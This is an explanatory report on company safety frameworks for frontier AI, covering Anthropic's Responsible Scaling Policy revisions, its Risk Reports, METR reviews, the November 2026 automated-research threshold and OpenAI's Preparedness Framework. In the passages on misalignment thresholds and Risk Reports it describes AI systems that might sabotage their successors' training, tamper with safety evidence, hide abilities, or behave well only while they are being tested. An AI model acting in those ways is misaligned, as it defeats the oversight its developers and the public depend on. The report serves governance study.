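# Company safety frameworks, government regulation and public participation in setting the rules for frontier AI

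## What company safety frameworks are and who else could set the rules

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities of its models would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since created legal duties based on these documents. Companies still write the frameworks for their own products, but governments and advocates of public deliberation want a say in what they contain.

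The frameworks cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule for "the most advanced models" therefore applies to new systems as they appear, without being amended. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines the frontier by what systems can do rather than by a fixed amount of training computation. It also includes agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

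*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The harms at issue here are large and come from biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Companies and governments call such risks "severe" or "catastrophic", but they share no threshold of deaths or damage for either word. The World Internet Conference reserves "catastrophic and existential" for widespread harm that is hard to reverse and could threaten humanity's long-term survival, while other writers use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters.

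### How a framework works

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through one example in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such commitments and later led the writing of the third version of Anthropic's framework. His example begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model's ability to a harm. Few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still of those want to. The shortage of experts limits the risk, and an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that limit.

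The next element is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. His example is an AI's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests defining "substantial" as above 10 percent and assuming the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

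Testing for this is hard. The ideal experiment would be to give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can run laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, but these are slow and expensive, and when Karnofsky wrote, most developers relied on question-and-answer tests that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it is close. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or denying it tools, or overrate it because it has memorised similar questions. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when test results suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

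The next step is to put safeguards in place. In the example, the developer must stop determined users from getting the advice out of the model. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove its training to refuse. The company then uses the test results and the safeguards to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. Companies publish the framework itself and, in varying detail, the evidence behind such decisions.

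Company safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments. As Karnofsky describes them, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays its work if they are not ready. People who expect dangerous abilities next year and people who expect them never can both agree to such a commitment, because it requires little until a model has the capability. Its weakness is that it depends on tests to detect that capability, and Karnofsky concedes that no test will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. He also thinks the method is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

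### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts general-purpose models in a "systemic risk" class when their training took more than 10^25 operations. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate and forecast it early. But it is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms all raise a model's abilities with no extra computation. A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

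A capability threshold describes something a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is met when a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the harm, but they don't account for how many people would try to cause it or how well society could defend itself.

A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds the most principled kind of threshold but also the least usable, because estimates of AI risk are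 still highly unreliable. They recommend setting risk thresholds first, using them to work out where the capability thresholds should lie, and then deciding mainly by the capability thresholds. Without risk thresholds, a company may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, though it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

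Another choice is whether to count residual risk, which remains once safeguards are in place, or marginal risk, which a model adds to the risk from other developers' models. Suppose one company already offers a model with weak safeguards that can help a novice make a weapon, and a second company releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards. The second model's residual risk is high, but its marginal risk is close to zero because an attacker could already get the help elsewhere.

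A serious argument for the marginal standard is that a company that holds back alone may lose its place at the frontier without protecting anyone. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the level of risk for everyone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) accepts that this collective action problem is real, but also notes that a company allowed to proceed when its marginal risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small.

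### From the first framework to the Seoul commitments

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was consulting with developers in 2023 under the name ARC Evals. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, promising to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The policy acknowledged that the scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher levels described systems that nobody had yet made.

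METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the general case for such policies a week later. According to METR, a good policy states the limits beyond which scaling up is unsafe, the protections in place, the tests that give early warning, what the company will do if a model passes the limits, and how others can check that the company keeps its word. METR hoped that such policies would give the world practice for later regulation. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for law.

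METR also allowed a company to continue past its own limits if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company should then tell its staff, its board and government authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A year later, Karnofsky also allowed for "escape clauses". The people who designed the pledge to stop therefore saw it as conditional from the beginning, which many later readers of the frameworks missed.

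Governments became involved in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Naver from South Korea, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still traces its origin to these commitments.

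Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, companies should set the thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For most of the leading developers that is the United States, however many users they have elsewhere. Other countries have a role only through international agreements that the home government has joined. The 'as appropriate' wording leaves open how much input even home governments should have. The companies also undertook to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including the public, take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company that involves nobody can keep this promise by saying so.

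### What the frameworks share

The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The most detailed comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), whose December 2025 edition was still current in November 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

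| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

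The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All twelve companies have provided for changing their policies, but four have no conditions for halting development. METR counted stated intentions, so the full marks for accountability mean less than they seem to.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a graded review by the advocacy group and a panel of outside experts, still found no published framework at Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. It also found none at Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

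The table's rows on halting are now the most out of date. The same review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. All four are among the eight companies that METR had credited with conditions for halting development. Over the same period, the dangers became less hypothetical. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that the best models seemed far from any tripwire then under discussion. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos was finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human guidance, and the company would not release it without tight restrictions.

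### Five questions for any set of rules

Company policies, statutes and the recommendations of a citizens' panel differ greatly in form, but they can be compared by asking five questions: who sets the threshold, who judges whether a model has crossed it, who may change the rule, what happens if the rule is broken, and what say the public has.

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that they see a new model's abilities first and can adapt quickly. They can test a rule and replace it within months if it proves unworkable. The argument for governments is legitimacy. Setting an acceptable level of risk means weighing harms to some people against benefits to others, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to do it. But many governments are poorly equipped for the task. A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries, based on public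 information up to August 2026, found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, and that most were weak in technical evaluation and verification. Lawmakers have mostly settled on a middle course, in which the company writes the thresholds and the law requires it to publish them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach across several US states and abroad.

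Whoever writes the threshold, the company usually judges whether test results show that a model has crossed it. The company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't, because a crossed threshold brings expensive safeguards or a delay. Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its framework in 2026. Williams and Freund welcome the risk reports that the new version introduced, but object that the company will still be "grading its own homework" until independent reviewers are regularly involved.

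Companies also revise their rules often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, given how little anyone knew at the start, but it becomes a problem if a company can raise a threshold that its model is approaching. It therefore matters who has to approve a change and whether outsiders learn of it in time to object.

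When a model crosses a threshold, the company breaches its framework only if it then fails to do what it promised. The main penalty for breaching a voluntary framework is embarrassment. Karnofsky did not expect such promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and wanted outside auditors and regulation to take over. OpenAI now has a voluntary framework and, since May 2026, a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company's practices match Californian and European legal requirements.

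### How much say the public can have

A company informs the public when it publishes its safety framework or its test results. It consults the public when it asks for views but remains free to ignore them. It gives the public the power to decide when it is bound by the public's answer. Companies and governments describe all three as participation, although they differ greatly in how much influence the public has.

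Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a finer scale, from level 0 to level 5, which they illustrate with rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At level 0 the company writes the rules alone, even if it publishes them. At level 1 it chooses a question, convenes a public process and interprets the recommendations as it likes. At level 2 the participants produce finished rules that take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3 the company has no veto if the rules are feasible and within the remit. At level 4 the process is triggered automatically, so the company no longer chooses when to ask. At level 5 public bodies also govern how and when such processes run.

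Supporters of moving up this scale argue that decisions about AI distribute power over people who never agreed to them, and that a fair process can make the outcome more legitimate and better informed. Ovadya and colleagues also argue that sharing some critical decisions is in a company's interest because forced regulation or the loss of public trust would be worse for it. They do not recommend the highest level in every case. A panel that is unrepresentative, badly briefed or open to manipulation can bind a company to a poor decision, so giving a panel more power requires a better process and a company that can legally or technically commit itself to the result.

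Involving the public in setting frontier AI thresholds is difficult because some of the evidence is technical and some is secret for good reason. A panel of citizens would struggle to judge whether a model has crossed a virology threshold. But experts have no special authority on how much risk to accept or for which benefits, and other industries have consulted the public on that question. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulators, who held public consultations on their safety goals in the early 1980s.

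## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made the biggest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with regular public risk assessments, a list of safety goals, and a few commitments to delay that depend on what competitors do. The first serious test of the new version came nine months later, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

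### The promise to stop, 2023 to 2025

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set required protections for each. As Williams and Freund summarise it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before reaching that level. The company also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which still exists, to run the policy.

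Version 2.0 (October 2024) kept the promise but loosened many of the rules around it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and stopped fixing its tests in advance. Staff would instead argue, model by model, that a system was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger point, because nobody could measure the distance that precisely. It explained that the three-month deadline had favoured frequent tests over good ones, and that the best tests changed faster than the board could approve them. These reasons are believable, and the company had already missed some of its own requirements in small ways, but every one of these changes left more to its judgment.

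Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, with version 2.2, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third security level had to withstand. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

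Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with the central commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic released Version 3.0 of the policy two weeks later.

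### The collective action argument

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the total risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, and one company's restraint controls only its own share. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the more careful one stops for a year to build better safeguards while the other keeps going with weak ones. Society still faces the danger from the second company's models, and the least careful developer now sets the pace at the frontier. The company that stopped is also less able to do safety research on the newest systems and to influence policy. Everyone would be safer if both had stopped, but neither can bring that about alone.

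Anthropic concludes that its old promise, which applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", could have made the world less safe. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore changed the promise before it had been required to stop. That counts in its favour, since a company looks much worse if it finds a flaw in its promise only when keeping it would require a sacrifice. But it also means that nobody has seen whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise.

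Anthropic accepts that the argument calls for outside control of the whole industry. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which companies must produce a risk analysis and which analyses are good enough. Governments should harmonise their rules so that developers can't gain by choosing the most lenient country. Until then, standards bodies and auditors could do some of this work on a voluntary basis. Anthropic handles its existing legal duties, such as those under California law, in separate documents.

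### Four thresholds and two columns

The current policy centres on a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company says it will use its recommendations for the industry to guide its planning and lobbying, but that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The entries below condense the table.

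| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve its present protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
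| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research in key fields | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attack testing | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

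A model meets the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic already applies protections meant for this level. They include classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. The company expects to meet the industry standard continuously at this level, but it does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

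For novel weapons, the imagined attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, but without any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide it through designing and spreading a new agent. A model crosses the threshold if it can take such a specialist's place for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. This is the first place where the two columns differ widely. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which should stop most operations by leading state hackers, while its own plan promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses.

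The third threshold concerns what the AI itself might do, and applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal and hide what they are doing. Anthropic thinks the danger will come first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The required argument that sabotage is unlikely can be simple while models are weak, but it must become much more elaborate once a model might be able to recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

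The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It recommends that developers protect themselves even against their own chief executives, because a person in control of an unrestricted model with this capability could do enormous damage. Its own plan for the same threshold consists of projects and reports, and the company states that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

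The table has no row for cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice the company has to deal with them. The omission is even stranger because hacking was the ability that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model.

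### What doubled progress means

Anthropic meets the research threshold if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires progress at double the earlier rate.

The company gives an example of doubled progress. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply effective computation by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress fits two normal years of gains into one, which multiplies effective computation by 9 × 9 = 81. Because the gains compound, doubling the rate squares the yearly multiple instead of doubling it to 18.

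If compute still grows only threefold in the fast year of Anthropic's example, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Anthropic does not spell this out. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimates how much more productive researchers' labour would have to become. She assumes that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast, and that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that simple model, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

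If she is roughly right, a company that meets this threshold is already far into the process the threshold is supposed to warn about. Anthropic says that earlier, less demanding thresholds may be sensible, but version 3.4 does not include any.

Two further conditions narrow the definition. The company must compare the new pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still faster progress.

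Anthropic has revised this wording twice. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the progress of models, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July change fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, because a steady trend may stay steady. It also means that AI could be doing most of the research at Anthropic without meeting this test, as long as other causes slowed progress enough to offset AI's contribution.

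### Risk Reports and the people who approve them

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its deployed models and on unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. For each threat, the company describes the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and review what has changed since the last report, including any safety goals it missed. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

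Staff write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

The procedure changes if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The collective action argument was made for this situation, in which the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and Anthropic wants to continue because its own models add little to it. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve such a report. The company must also set out how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press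 for regulation. Anthropic has kept much of what METR asked in 2023 of companies that go past their own limits, though it does not promise to notify any government directly.

Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for an external review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. But changes to the policy itself need only the board's approval, "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust can therefore refuse to approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but the policy gives it no veto over an amendment that removes the need for its approval. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

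Anthropic must obtain external review of a report if it covers a model that the company has concluded is past the threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Company insiders and the Trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. In a compulsory review, Anthropic must share everything except what it has to withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the reviewers may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. Below the threshold, Anthropic runs external reviews as an experiment and negotiates the terms each time.

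*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes the company's 186-page report covering February to July. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its view of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence because the models had outgrown its best tests.

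Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is largely a structured argument. The misalignment chapter is based on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe misalignment across all settings would be very unlikely to go unnoticed. It then lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment.

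METR reviewed that chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had openly criticized the previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone reading only the February report would have had no easy way to catch this, so outside access is valuable even when the reviewer agrees with the company's conclusion.

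Alongside the reports, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress publicly and says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one success. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building a method of attacking its own chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It met the goal in October, almost three months early. Goals like this are easier to verify than a claim that risk is low, and they give safety teams a deadline to cite when they need money and staff, but the company only has to explain itself if it misses one.

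### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy keeps a conditional form of the old promise. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The delay ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

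These promises apply if Anthropic has a comfortable lead or if everyone in the industry is careful. They do not cover a close race against rivals whose safeguards are weak or unknown, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. A single secretive competitor would prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all of them. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause.

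Critics, including the Future of Life Institute, see this as a broken commitment, and a comparison of the texts supports them. The missing safeguard was a reason to stop under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 it is a reason to write a more careful report, unless one of the competitor scenarios applies. Mowshowitz discussed how the threshold definitions had changed by August under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". He also complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections in the Risk Report without changing its conclusions. After reading the company's share prospectus in October, he concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, and that its core business plan was to use AI to speed up AI development.

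Even in 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3, did not expect voluntary pledges to hold for long. On that view, a pledge to stop was always a temporary way to get standards started while governments caught up. This is a fair account of what the designers thought, but it is less satisfactory as an answer to employees, customers or officials who took the sentence about not training dangerous models at face value.

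Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's larger strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company at the frontier starts a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell rival firms that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he says, the rivals become interested in it. Amodei admits many mistakes, but says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now wants legislation to slow all frontier AI development.

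Amodei's argument is hard to reconcile with the policy's. If a safety practice spreads because one company is known for it, then a credible promise to stop might have spread too, and giving it up showed competitors that they could do the same. Amodei would presumably answer that a company sets the most effective example when it is in the lead, and that a company that stops soon loses its lead. The main disagreement is over how much influence a company keeps after it stops, and for how long, which nobody has tested.

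Williams and Freund, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, take a middle position. They accept that there is a collective action problem but do not take the company's word about its own risk. The new policy gives outsiders far more to examine than the old one did, but less to enforce.

### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic reached its research threshold through a series of documents, most of them written for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing with the company's safety reports.

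| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | AI and other factors are speeding up progress, but "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold; it has not designated any current model as past it |
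| 9 November | Report on the new Mythos 5.2 model | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. In the second amendment Anthropic explained that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the company only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. There is a good reason for this rule, since the research behind test scores is months old by the time they show that progress has sped up. On 2 November Anthropic had admitted that it had once recognised such an acceleration only afterwards.

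METR had been examining the same question from inside the company since August, and published its findings on 5 November, between the two amendments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) traces this view to the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public version accurately said "less than a factor of 2", but misled readers about how close the models were to the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned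 towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

By October, most of the METR team believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The size of the overall speed-up is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later jump look bigger than it is. This matters because the policy's threshold requires a comparison with the fastest sustained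 pace.

Cotra read the same published evidence and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not seen the unredacted material. Four days later the company agreed that the threshold was met, but it based this judgment on its forecasts.

Outsiders cannot check either judgment very far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable for a company that thinks the whole field is moving too quickly, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also want the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the current Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Under the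 policy, he is also one of the two people who approve the Risk Reports.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the measures in its own column of the table. The company must pursue unconventional security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models for hidden dangerous tendencies. It must also publish Risk Reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. Meeting the threshold does not create a general duty to delay. The compulsory review of redacted reports and the competitor promises both depend on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming one. The competitor promises extend to a model that the company will "imminently develop", so read literally they could already apply, but only if Anthropic also has the required evidence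 about its rivals.

In its 10 November filing, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications and will report further. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reports that the company had said in its 2 November amendment that it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of model development. It had also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive generations safely without meaningful human supervision. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still current.

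### What the public can see

Anthropic keeps every version of the policy online, usually with the changes marked, and since July it has had to say when it redacts part of a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes also publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

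Anthropic's safety policy gives the public no part in setting its thresholds. The company once asked a sample of Americans what values its models should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, but the policy has no comparable step. Anthropic usually asks outside experts it trusts to comment on its Risk Reports, but it does not promise any consultation on how much risk is acceptable or which benefits would justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the date it takes effect, so people outside the company may first learn of a new threshold on the day it begins to apply.

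## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

If a model reaches Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. Anthropic gave up a similar promise in February 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. It suspended some of the work but never announced a complete halt. It also tightened its security, and it cleared the model for release 25 days later.

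OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the document, but OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, so version 2 appears to still be in force.

### Which risks OpenAI tracks

The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI applies five tests to decide whether to track a capability. There must be a plausible path from the capability to a harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure how close a model is to causing it. The risk must also be "net new", meaning people could not have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of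 2021. Finally, the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

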